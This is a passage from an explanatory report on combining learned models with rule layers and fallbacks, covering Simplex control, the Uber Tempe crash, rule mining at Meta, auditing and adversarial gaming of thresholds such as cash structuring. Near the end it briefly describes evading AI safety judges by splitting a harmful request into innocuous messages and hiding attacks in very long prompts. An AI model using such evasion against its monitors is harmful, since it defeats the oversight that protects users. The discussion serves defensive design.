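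A robot may have one controller that chooses where to go and another that steers. Giving each its own fallback isn't enough if one fallback relies on the other controller. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a rover that must never run out of power. When its battery gets low, the fallback for choosing destinations sends it back to the last charging station.

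When the rover should turn back depends on its steering fallback, which guarantees that the return trip uses no more energy than the rover has used since leaving the station. Suppose the rover has used 30 watt-hours and can use up to 1 more before the next check. If it carries on until then, it may need 31 to get back. It should therefore turn round when it has 32 left, which covers the 1 it could use before the next check and the 31 for the return.

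The learned steering controller gives no such guarantee and might take a longer route home. Both switches therefore have to trigger together, even if the steering looks safe on its own. A published standard for unmanned aircraft also covers those with more than one fallback.

Fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and also about to enter forbidden airspace. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may pull up and enter that airspace. A combined system could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more and take longer to build.

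### When the monitor is wrong

A small error in measured speed can cause a crash. Suppose the car approaching the wall is travelling at 21 m/s, but its sensor reads 20. The monitor switches at 35 metres, as before, but the car needs about 38 metres to stop. It covers 10.5 metres before the brakes take hold and hits the wall at 7 m/s. The monitor should use the highest speed consistent with the sensor reading.

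The monitor's model of the machine can also be wrong, as when it assumes dry-road braking on a wet road. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that require the fallback to work in every state the machine might reach under a range of possible disturbances. The wider the range, the earlier the monitor has to intervene. Measuring the road's grip more accurately may therefore reduce nuisance activations more than any change to the switching logic.

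A fallback can cause an accident if it acts on bad data. If an F-16's navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added hardware and software checks for such failures. Other systems check that each component is still sending signals and that its readings are plausible.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was in control, with a human operator behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on its investigation, includes a timeline from the car's data.

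| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The system classified her as a bicycle that was not moving |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It changed to "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
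| 1.2 | 43 mph | It changed to a bicycle fully in the car's path and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the system never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect her steady movement across the road. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

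Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Auto GCAS also waits to avoid false alarms, but it leaves enough time for the recovery. Uber's delay began only when preventing a collision already required harder braking than the system was allowed to use, so by the system's own limits, the car had already left the safe set.

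Those limits were a maximum braking rate of 7 m/s² and a maximum increase of 5 m/s² per second. The car therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained. Under these limits, a car at about 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop. With a one-second delay it needs about 62 metres, or just over three seconds of travel at that speed. The radar had detected the woman from more than 100 metres away, so a monitor that tracked her correctly could have stopped the car even with the delay.

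When the second ended, the system still could not avoid the collision within its limits. Its design did not allow it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. A fallback also needs instructions for collisions it cannot avoid, because hitting someone at a lower speed is less likely to kill them.

Uber relied on the operator as the main fallback, but the system gave no alert when it began to hold back the brakes. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its failure to guard against operators losing concentration when the automation usually works.

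The Volvo's own emergency braking might have served as an independent fallback, but it turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said that the radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. The car lacked the switching logic to use both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been worse.

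After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving.

Vehicles increasingly use large models to interpret camera images and plan what to do. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose putting a Simplex layer around such models, with a monitor that applies rules to an explicit description of nearby objects. They warn that perception errors carry over into that description, even if the rules are sound. They want the perception model to report how uncertain it is, under what conditions its answers are reliable, and when it does not recognise something. The paper sets out a research agenda and does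 not report tests of a finished system.

Uber's software had a category for objects it did not recognise, but treated them as stationary. A more cautious monitor would treat an unknown object beside the road as one that might move into the car's path. It would then slow the car for some bushes and rubbish bins, and engineers would have to judge how many false alarms passengers will accept.

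## Moving decisions from the model to rules in a running system

The boundary around a learned controller depends mostly on physics, so it can stay the same for years, but a team that classifies data or payments can move its boundary every week. The team studies the model's answers, finds cases that the model always decides the same way, and writes rules for them. When rules are learned from a fixed dataset, the work is done once the search ends. Rules in a running system can go out of date, and the team loses some of the evidence about them once they replace the model on those cases.

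### Meta's classifier for privacy controls

Meta has to know what each piece of stored data is before it can apply privacy controls, such as limits on how long to keep it. In June 2026, Meta described a system that classifies these "assets", which include table columns, log fields and inputs to machine-learning models. An asset's name is often not enough to classify it. A field called "age" may hold a person's age, which needs strict protection, or how long a cache may keep an item, which doesn't.

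Rules settle about 85% of requests in under 10 milliseconds, or about 40 including the time to gather information about the asset. A language model handles the other 15%, taking seconds per request and roughly 400 times as much compute. If checking the rules takes 1 unit of compute and every request goes through them first, the average request takes 1 + 0.15 × 400 = 61 units, 60 of them for the model. Raising rule coverage to 90% would cut the average by a third, to 41 units, so the team has a strong incentive to keep adding rules.

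The model receives a short summary of the evidence for and against each category, such as where the data came from and which team owns it. The software first removes any existing privacy label so that the model can't copy it. Each result includes a record of the rule that matched, if any, and the versions of the rules, prompt and evidence. Meta's engineers used one such record to reconstruct a past decision without running the model again.

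### How a candidate becomes a live rule

Meta's procedure has six steps:

1. Software searches labelled assets for patterns. A condition on a single field needs at least two matching assets and 80% purity, meaning that at least 80% of the matches belong to the same category. A combination of conditions needs ten examples and 95% purity, and has to hold up on random halves of the data.
2. The team tests each candidate on human-reviewed assets that the search did not use. Candidates that fail go on a blocklist for a limited time.
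3. The rule runs in shadow mode on realistic traffic.
4. A person reviews any rule that could reduce the protection of sensitive data, and has to approve it before it goes live.
5. The team publishes the rule in a new version of the rule set and switches the live system to that version in one step. Published versions never change, so engineers can replay old decisions.
6. The team revises or retires the rule if the pattern goes stale or quality drops.

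The thresholds in the first step only select candidates for testing. With two examples, 80% purity requires both to agree, and a condition no better than a coin toss would pass a quarter of the time. With ten examples, 95% purity requires all ten to agree. A condition that is right 75% of the time would pass about once in 18 attempts, so a search through 1,000 such conditions would find about 56 that pass. Checking random halves of the same ten examples can't show that these conditions are unreliable, because all ten examples agree. Meta sets a higher standard for release but doesn't publish the figure.

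*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) gives figures for a system that resolves faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud network. An agent investigates each new kind of fault freely. After ten successful runs with no safety violations, and the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of them, the software can lock in that sequence and use the model only to interpret information. After 50 successful runs in that form, rules can replace the model completely if its classifications were at least 99% consistent, the rules cover all the variation seen so far, and a person has reviewed the logic. Over eight months, the share of runs that used rules alone rose from zero to about 45%. The model's cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so the total bill fell by more than 40%.

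A model can be consistently wrong, so the test depends on how the team judges whether a run succeeded. Network engineers can check whether a fault has gone away, but a wrong privacy label may cause no visible fault, so human-reviewed labels matter more for Meta.

### What went wrong at Meta

Meta hides some fields from the model and bars automatically learned rules from using them. A bug in the handling of these fields made rules fail silently and sent their cases to the model. Coverage seemed to level off even as the team added rules. Fixing the bug raised coverage at once and significantly reduced the number of model calls. Both layers return results in the same format, so the format did not reveal the failure to the systems that use those results. A team can catch this kind of bug by regularly sending each rule's test cases through the live system and checking that the rule, not the model,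 answered them.

Another time, a broad rule raised coverage but lowered recall on a sensitive category (the share of its assets that the system found). The team saw the drop in shadow mode and narrowed the rule before release. Even a precise rule can lower recall. Suppose 100 of 10,000 assets are sensitive and the model finds 90 of them. A new rule marks 2,000 assets as ordinary and is right about 1,980, but the other 20 are sensitive, and the model had found 18 of those. Recall falls from 90% to 72%, although the rule's precision is 99%.

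The third problem was that the team measured progress against the wrong labels. One round of tuning seemed to improve the classifier when the team scored it against the same model's earlier answers. Scoring it against a fixed set of human-reviewed labels showed no improvement, and the changes had made the classifier follow the privacy policy less closely.

This is the company's own account, and it gives few error rates. The 85% measures the rules' share of the work, not how well they do it. Meta adds that another team compared the design with three alternatives and chose it. That team found its decisions more consistent and easier to debug and audit than those of systems that relied on a language model throughout, but Meta gives no figures. A talk summary published by the engineering conference @Scale describes driving the system's language-model use "toward near-zero". That target is risky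 because the remaining cases tend to be the hardest to write rules for. Each new rule should still pass the marginal test, with the reduction in compute counted as part of the penalty for using the model.

### Mistakes that rules inherit

*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that language models tend to confuse related categories. A rule learned from a model's answers can repeat these systematic mistakes. If the mistakes were random, the correct answers would outnumber them, and the rule could be more accurate than the model. Suppose a model labels every device identifier as system data when the policy treats it as personal. A rule learned from those labels would have 100% purity and would never disagree with the model in shadow mode, so only labels from an independent source could show that the rule was wrong.

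*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that small text classifiers trained on a language model's labels became less accurate and less stable, especially on rare categories. Those classifiers were learned models, but a rule miner that uses the same labels starts with the same labeling mistakes.

A language model that writes rules can also add conditions that nobody asked for. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) studied rules that a model had extracted from programmers' comments on each other's code at GA technologies, a Japanese company. Of the 56 clauses they checked from 12 rules, two were explicit in the original comments, 38 added conditions to something in the comments, and 16 had no source they could find. A second model applies these rules, so they aren't strictly a rule layer, but people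 who approve any extracted rule should see the cases or comments behind it.

### Why rule sets keep growing

The computer maker DEC used a rule-based program called XCON to configure its machines. After seven years it had 6,200 rules, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987), and about half of them changed every year. XCON still worked satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

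Algorithms that learn rules usually penalize each additional rule, but a team that adds rules one at a time may apply no such penalty. Exceptions accumulate in the same way. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that alert security analysts to suspicious activity. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The paper estimates that 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years later. Analysts tend to review a rule when it raises too many alerts, and an exception stops the alerts that would have prompted another review.

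Teams need a better reason to keep a rule than how often it fires. Asada and colleagues looked at 79 further comments in which the reviewing model cited one of the 12 rules, and in 45 of them the model requested no change to the code. The company had deleted only 37 of the 544 rules it had deployed.

Judging rules one at a time can also mislead. Aparício and colleagues point out that some fraud rules add cards or email addresses to a blocklist that other rules check. Switching off a rule that seems useless could therefore stop a useful one from working. The team should replay past cases through the whole system with and without the rule, rebuilding any lists that the rule would have changed.

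Large cuts to the rules need the same test. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at SF Express, a Chinese delivery company, where a practitioner replaced 62 rules for handling disputes over damaged parcels with a decision tree of four. Accuracy fell to 66.8%, below what language models achieved with no rules.

Some rules exist only because an older model made a particular mistake. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, replayed five past failures of coding agents with and without their fixes. The current model finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't occur even without the fix. The study covers one person's files, with three runs per condition, so it only suggests how often fixes become unnecessary. A team can prepare for outdated rules by recording each rule's owner, purpose and source cases, the model version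 it was meant to correct, and a date for testing it again.

### Labels that stop arriving

Mistakes made by a live rule can go unnoticed. The model no longer runs on the cases the rule handles, so neither a disagreement between the two nor a low confidence score can trigger a review, and those cases may no longer get labeled.

Selective labels are labels that exist only for cases an earlier decision selected. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, in which a test can look more or less accurate than it is if only some patients go on to have the definitive examination. According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), insurers traditionally investigate claims that trigger expert rules, so they observe fraud only among the claims they investigate. If a kind of fraud triggered no rule,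 insurers would have no labels to use in writing a rule that catches it.

The remedy is to send a small random share of cases past the rules. Suppose a system with Meta's costs receives a million requests a month and its rules settle 850,000. The team also sends 1% of those, or 8,500, to the model, while the rules' answers stand. This adds 3.4 million units of compute to the usual 61 million, an increase of 5.6%. People then review every disagreement and a tenth of the agreements:

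| Audited cases | Number | Reviewed | Rule found wrong | Estimated rule errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and model disagree | 300 | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Rule and model agree | 8,200 | 820 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,120 | 128 | 200 |

At $2 per review, human review costs $2,240 a month. The rules are wrong on about 200 of the 8,500 cases, or 2.4%, which suggests about 20,000 errors a month overall. Reviewing only the disagreements would have missed about 80 of the 200 errors, or 40%. Reviewing the agreements matters because the rules came from the model and may share its mistakes. The estimate of 80 is rough because it rests on just eight observed errors.

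A rule that settles only 500 cases a month would contribute about five to this audit. The team can sample cases from such rules at a higher rate and weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection, so that a case with a 10% chance counts as ten. The cases have to be chosen at random, with known chances. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that two established methods of correcting estimates with human labels are valid because of this sampling and need no assumptions about how the model errs.

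### Auditing decisions that block something

Reviewing a blocked payment may not reveal whether it was fraudulent, so a company has to let some through to find out. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how Stripe did this with its fraud model. In one example, the model would block 100,000 of a million payments. Stripe lets through a random 5% of those, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment in the sample represents 20 that the model would block, so about 80,000 of those are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments are among those the model accepts, so it catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%.

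If each missed fraud cost $100, the 4,000 frauds in that audit would cost $400,000. Manapat imagines a budget of $10,000 a month, which would cover only 100 frauds, or about 125 payments at this fraud rate. Manapat therefore recommends letting through a larger share of payments near the blocking threshold, where the answer is least certain, and perhaps only one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with the highest scores.

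Retraining also suffers without such a sample. Manapat describes a fraud model that the company retrained a year after launch on data that lacked the payments the model had been blocking. The new model did much worse. Rules that block payments also remove training data, which can leave a model unprepared to handle those cases if they are returned to it.

If a veto prevents irreversible harm, people should judge a random sample of the blocked actions instead of letting any through.

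Audits also use the reviewer time that automation was meant to save. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated this on a public dataset of online payments, with labels arriving three days late. When the system audited 5% of payments, people reviewed 27.0% in total, because weak evidence left more payments for them to decide. Auditing 10% cut the total to 23.2%, but auditing 20% raised it to 29.5%, and auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. The best rate differed on other datasets.

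Deng also proves that old labels can't establish today's error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change. The simulated system could automatically approve payments only where it could show that no more than 2% were fraudulent. With 10% audited and no allowance for change, it automated 84.4% of payments. Allowing for a daily rise of 0.05 percentage points in the fraud rate reduced that share to 5.4%. Deng's system applied thresholds to a model's score, but evidence about a rule becomes outdated in the same way, so the audits have to continue after release.

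### When decisions should move back to the model

A rule should stop making decisions as soon as it can no longer read its input. In Malik's system, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a rule-based procedure failed. The software handed the interpretation back to the model, then restored the rules after a series of clean runs. This works only for failures that software can detect, so the team needs audits to find rules that run smoothly but give wrong answers.

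If audits show that a rule now fails the marginal test, its cases should go back to the model. A rule can start to fail because the cases have changed or because a new model handles them better. A sudden change in the number of cases a rule settles is an early warning that the team can measure without labels. A policy change is a reason to suspend the affected rules the same day, but the team has to update the model's instructions before sending it those cases.

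Moving cases to the model doesn't always help. SF Express's rules approve any case that no other rule settles. Zha and colleagues tested sending some of those cases to a language model instead.

| Test cases | Share sent to the model | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 993 used to develop the rules | 13.3% | −1.0 points |
| 1,462 held out | 15.6% | −2.9 points |
| 894 from a recent week | 19.7% | −4.3 points |

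The model was about 8, 19 and 22 points less accurate than automatic approval on the cases it received (the last column divided by the share sent). It rejected too many valid claims. The comparison may be biased toward the rules, because the people who supplied the labels had already seen the system's recommendation. On a separate set of 139 cases, the rules were right 74.1% of the time, while a language model with no rules was right 82.7% of the time. The company would need new labels from people who hadn't seen either answer to know which layer should handle these cases now.

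The model also needs spare capacity for when rules are suspended. In a system with compute requirements like Meta's, suspending rules that settle 10% of requests would raise the model's share of requests from 15% to 25% and total compute by two-thirds. If the model can't handle the extra requests, the team can hold the less urgent cases or send them to people. Cases under a rule that enforces a legal duty or prevents irreversible harm shouldn't go to the model while the rule is suspended. The system should block those actions or wait for a person to decide.

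## Finding the gaps that adversaries use

Random audits measure how often a rule is wrong on the cases that happen to arrive. An adversary who finds a case the system gets wrong can send it repeatedly, so a mistake that is rare among ordinary customers can become common within a week.

The handoff also lets adversaries choose which layer they face. Suppose the rules miss 30% of the frauds they handle, the model misses 5%, and 40% of frauds happen to go to the rules. The system then misses 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15% of frauds. If fraudsters learn what sends a payment to the rules and can easily arrange it, the miss rate rises to 30%, although neither layer has changed.

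Besides steering a case to the weaker layer, adversaries can stay just under a known threshold, exploit differences in how the two layers process the same input, split one act into parts that each pass, or overload the layer that costs most to run.

### Cash deposits and the $10,000 line

Since 1970, US law has required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. The rule is public and easy to read, so anyone who wants to avoid a report knows to stay below that amount. Breaking up a large sum for this purpose is called structuring, or smurfing. Structuring had become a recognised problem by the mid-1980s, according to *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023).

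According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, Congress banned structuring in October 1986 because some appeals courts did not treat it as a crime. In January 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence of that knowledge. Congress removed the requirement that September, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the person meant to avoid the report.

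Congress therefore backed up the $10,000 rule with a ban that depends on the customer's purpose, which a dollar threshold can't determine. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, says the ban covers cash "in any amount", at one or more banks, on one or more days. It warns that a deposit of $9,900 on Monday and another on Wednesday don't prove structuring, and that the bank should look at the account's history. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, says a bank doesn't have to add together deposits from different days for the cash report, but should file a separate report of suspicious activity if it suspects structuring. The fixed rule handles large deposits, and bank staff have to judge whether those just below the threshold are suspicious.

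FinCEN's *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring* describes a limousine operator who deposited about $140,000 in cash over five months of 2007. All but two of his roughly 15 deposits were between $9,000 and $9,900. Once, he handed over two stacks of $10,000, then took $100 out of each when the teller began to prepare a report. A judge convicted him on one of two counts, although prosecutors had no sign that the money came from a crime. A ban on gaming a rule can therefore punish people the rule was not meant to catch.

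### How a threshold changes behaviour

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who can change their own features at a cost. Suppose passing a test is worth $b$ to a person, and raising the measured feature costs $c$ per unit. Someone with a true value of $x$ will move up to a published threshold $t$ if $c(t - x)$ is no more than $b$, or

$$
x \ge t - \frac{b}{c}.
$$

The threshold attracts everyone within a distance of $b/c$ below it.

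Suppose a lender wants to approve people who have at least $5,000 in savings, and checks their balance on the day they apply. Approval is worth $400 to an applicant. Borrowing money for a day to raise the balance costs 20 cents per dollar, so it is worthwhile to borrow up to $2,000. There are 1,000 applicants, with savings spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and half of them are willing to borrow to top up their balance.

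| Published threshold | Unqualified applicants approved | Qualified applicants refused | Spent by qualified applicants on topping up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 100 | 0 | $0 |
| $6,000 | 50 | 50 | $5,000 |
| $7,000 | 0 | 100 | $20,000 |

At $5,000, half of the 200 people with between $3,000 and $5,000 top up and get through. Raising the threshold to $7,000 keeps them all out. But 200 people with between $5,000 and $7,000 now also fall short, and the lender refuses the half who won't pretend to have more than they do. The total number of errors stays at 100 only because the example spreads applicants evenly, but with any spread, a higher threshold leads the lender to wrongly refuse more honest people just above the original line.

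Making the feature harder to fake works better. If the lender used the average balance over six months, adding a dollar might cost the applicant $1 instead of 20 cents. The threshold's reach would shrink to $400, and a $5,000 threshold would let through 20 unqualified applicants without refusing anyone who qualified. Some applicants might also respond by saving more, which is what the lender wants.

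Governments face the same choice with cash. In September 2026, Blankenship reported in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that certain money-transfer and similar businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. Splitting $50,000 into deposits below a $10,000 threshold takes six deposits, and a $1,000 threshold raises that to 51. The lower threshold makes this kind of splitting, known as structuring, much harder, but it also puts many more honest customers into the reports.

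### Looking for bunching

If people adjust their amounts to stay under a threshold, more transactions than expected should appear just below it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the number of transactions at amounts further from the threshold, then compare the actual number just below the threshold with the curve.

In *How strong are international standards in practice*, Nershi (2025) looked for bunching in trades on cryptocurrency exchanges in the summer of 2020. An international standard called for identity checks on customers who traded at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries used that threshold, while Australia and the United States required checks on everyone, and Turkey had not yet adopted any. On exchanges with the threshold, Nershi found significant bunching below it in five of six pairings of cryptocurrency and ordinary currency. Nershi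 found no bunching below 1,000 dollars or euros on exchanges that checked everyone or nobody.

Nershi's estimates of 2 to 8 mean that there were about 20% to 80% more trades than expected in the $100 below the threshold. The paper describes the excess as two to eight times the expected number of trades, but its formula divides the excess over the whole $100 by the expected number in a single $10 band.

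The British Virgin Islands introduced the $1,000 threshold on 10 July. The share of bitcoin trades in the $10 band just below it then rose by 7.6 percentage points compared with unregulated exchanges. Nershi counted trades across 50 such bands, so an even spread would put 2% in each. The data begin only nine days before the change, too short a period to rule out an earlier trend.

Bunching doesn't prove that any particular trade was criminal, and some customers may have wanted privacy. But the exchanges also had a duty to watch for suspicious patterns, including trades sized to avoid a check. The bunching persisted, so Nershi concludes that this second, more flexible layer was not working.

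Jensen and colleagues ran a similar test on thresholds that customers aren't supposed to know. Spar Nord, a Danish bank where Jensen works, uses these thresholds to alert its staff. The researchers examined about 300,000 transactions of two types from 2019 and found no bunching. When the bank later dropped one of the thresholds, the researchers detected no change in the amounts.

The test would probably miss smurfing that involves only a small share of transactions. In simulations, it detected smurfing every time when criminals had split 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it detected nothing in the smaller dataset and succeeded with only two of three settings in the larger one. It also relies on smurfs staying close to the threshold, so it could miss someone who keeps transactions far below it.

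### Whether to keep the rules secret

These two studies seem to support keeping thresholds secret, since people bunched below a public threshold but not below a secret one. Cryptocurrency traders and customers of a Danish bank differ in many other ways, so secrecy may not fully explain the result. Still, it is hard to stay just below a threshold without knowing where it is.

Critics reply that confidential thresholds can leak. Jensen and colleagues cite several cases of bank employees who helped criminals launder money, and warn that confidential thresholds can give a false sense of security. People can also learn a threshold from the system's answers. Each attempt can halve the range where the threshold might lie, so seven attempts can narrow a range of $10,000 to less than $100. Limiting attempts slows this down but doesn't stop people from sharing what they learn.

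Hiding a threshold also changes what honest people do. Suppose the lender in the earlier example keeps its $5,000 threshold secret, and applicants wrongly believe it is $7,000. Half of the people with between $5,000 and $7,000 top up unnecessarily. The honest half don't apply, so they are as badly off as if the threshold really were $7,000. If applicants instead believe the threshold is $4,000, the lender does very well, because people who top up to $4,000 still fail. The lender loses this advantage once applicants share their results and work out the real threshold.

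The strongest objection to secret rules is that people can't challenge them. Tribunals could reject Robodebt's income averaging because people knew how it worked. Lenders in the United States must give specific reasons for refusing a loan, and each reason reveals something about their rules.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) offers a compromise for systems made of readable rules. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income under $5,000. When a refused 19-year-old asks why, the lender answers that it refuses people who have an income under $5,000 and are 20 or younger. That is true, because the lender does refuse everyone who fits that description, but it doesn't reveal that older people with the same income are also refused.

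The software starts with a rule that applies to the person and adds a few more conditions that the person meets. It chooses the conditions that make the explanation fit the fewest people in the training data. If an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the software reuses it, which reveals nothing new.

In tests on three credit datasets, simulated attackers could submit 2,000 applications each and use the answers to build a copy of the rules. The padded explanations revealed the outcome for fewer people than the plain rules. They also usually made the copies less accurate on two of the datasets, though the benefit was less clear on the third. Attackers sometimes learned little more than they would have from unexplained refusals. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that no defence can fully protect a system from someone who can ask enough questions.

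Zhong and colleagues aim to protect a company's intellectual property, but their method would also slow down people who want to game the rules. It could mislead honest applicants too. The 19-year-old may wait until 21 to apply again and be refused again, because age never mattered. The researchers argue that the lender could have split its rule into one for younger people and one for older people without changing any decision. But US lenders must accurately describe the factors they considered, and a lender that never considered age would struggle to defend listing it.

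It is reasonable to disclose rules that decide against someone, while those that only prompt a closer look can be kept secret. A person who loses a loan or a benefit needs to know the actual rule, but a secret threshold does much less harm to a customer whose transfer triggers a quick review. The bank should still assume that the threshold will eventually leak.

Random checks work even when everyone knows about them. Nershi suggests screening transactions of every size, with a probability that depends on the amount. Suppose an exchange checks 5% of trades under $1,000. Someone who moves $50,000 in 51 small trades has a 93% chance of being checked at least once, while someone who makes two small trades has a chance of about 10%. The random audits that supply missing labels can also serve as these checks, if the system acts on the results.

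### Splitting one act into parts that each pass

A limit on total payments can catch a large payment split into smaller ones, which a rule on single payments misses, but the designer has to decide which payments to add together and over what period.

A limit that resets at midnight allows almost twice the intended amount within a few minutes, so a total over the past 24 hours is safer. Longer periods catch slower splitting but affect more honest people. A shop that takes $3,000 in cash every day would exceed a weekly limit of $10,000 on its fourth day, every week. A high total should therefore usually lead to a review instead of an automatic refusal, and the review should ideally compare the total with the customer's own history.

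The designer also has to decide whose transactions belong together. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that banks were sometimes unsure which related cash transactions to combine when reporting totals above $10,000. Some law enforcement agencies told GAO that large combined reports about unrelated people were no use to them. Totals work best when grouped by something hard to change, such as the recipient of the money, because finding a new recipient is harder than opening a new account.

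Some splitting is visible only in the combined records of several organisations. FinCEN's *Structuring and Tax Charges* describes the head of a charity who structured over $1 million through more than 100 cash transactions, sometimes at several branches on the same day. Investigators noticed him when they reviewed reports from several financial institutions together.

Learned judges have the same weakness if they are given only one piece at a time. A filter that checks each message to a chatbot separately may pass a series of harmless-looking questions whose answers add up to something dangerous, so the judge's input needs to include the conversation so far. For an agent that takes actions, a fixed limit on the day's total, like the shop's limit on refunds, still applies even if the judge misses the pattern.

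### Steering a case to the weaker layer

In the merchant's system described at the start of this report, a rule accepts every payment under $10 unless the card is on the stolen list. The model might recognise that a thief is testing a newly stolen card with small payments, but it never receives those payments. The rule's 99.5% precision doesn't protect against this, because it was measured on payments that arrived before anyone was trying to exploit the rule.

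Closing one route can push people towards another. Criminals can mix illegal cash with the takings of a restaurant or other cash-heavy business, which gives large deposits an innocent explanation. Many of these businesses had to shut in spring 2020. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) reports that banks and money-transfer businesses then saw a statistically significant rise in structuring, and suggests that criminals had lost their usual cover. A team that closes a gap should therefore watch for increased use of related routes.

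The main defence is overlapping coverage, in which both layers check the same case. If the rules have a 30% chance of missing any given fraud, the model has a 5% chance, and either layer can stop a payment, then the system misses at most 5% of frauds, whichever layer the fraudster tries to route the payment to. If the two layers' misses are independent, it misses 1.5%. The drawbacks are more computation and more false positives, since either layer can now block an honest customer.

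The model needs to recheck only the payments that the rules accept, because a fraudster gains nothing from a rule that refuses payments. If that is still too expensive, it can check all the accepted payments above a certain value and a random share of the rest.

Adversaries can also exploit a learned gate. In Google's tests, a simple probe missed almost every attack hidden in a very long prompt.

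### When the layers read the same input differently

Suppose an invoice gives an amount as "1,500". In the United States this means one thousand five hundred, but in much of Europe the comma marks a decimal, so it means one and a half. If the rule layer uses the European reading, the amount passes a limit of 500. The payment software may then use the American reading and send one thousand five hundred. Both programs work as intended, and the gap exists only because they read the amount differently.

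Two layers can also disagree about an input when each prepares it separately. A rule may treat a missing date as "not overdue" while the model fills in an average. Or a rule may search a message's original text for banned words while the model receives a translated or shortened version. An adversary looks for an input that passes the checking layer as harmless but is interpreted differently by the part of the system that acts on it.

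The remedy is to interpret each input once. One program turns it into a record with fixed fields, such as an amount in cents and a currency. The rules, the model and the software that carries out the action all use that record. If the input could mean two things, the program should reject it or ask for clarification. Nobody should be able to change the record between the check and the action.

A mistake in a shared record affects every layer at once. For high-stakes decisions, the system can check the most important fields against a separate source. For instance, a bank could compare the amount on an invoice with the original purchase order.

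### A power grid under attack

A fallback can protect a system even when an adversary knows how to make the learned layer fail. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network had to keep the voltage from the solar panels within 3% of 480 volts. The fallback was a conventional controller that the researchers had proved safe.

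The switch uses a barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe set, like the car's spare distance in the braking example. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the switch predicts the value of $h$ one step ahead if the network's command $u$ goes through in the current state $x$. It hands control to the fallback if

$$
\hat{h}(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0,
$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the prediction and $\lambda$ is the largest error it could contain. The fallback also takes over if the grid is so close to its operating bounds that this error estimate might not hold.

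To test whether the switch fired too early, the researchers used a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the fallback took over at 492.1 volts on average, against a limit of 494.4. That was about three steps, or nine milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit.

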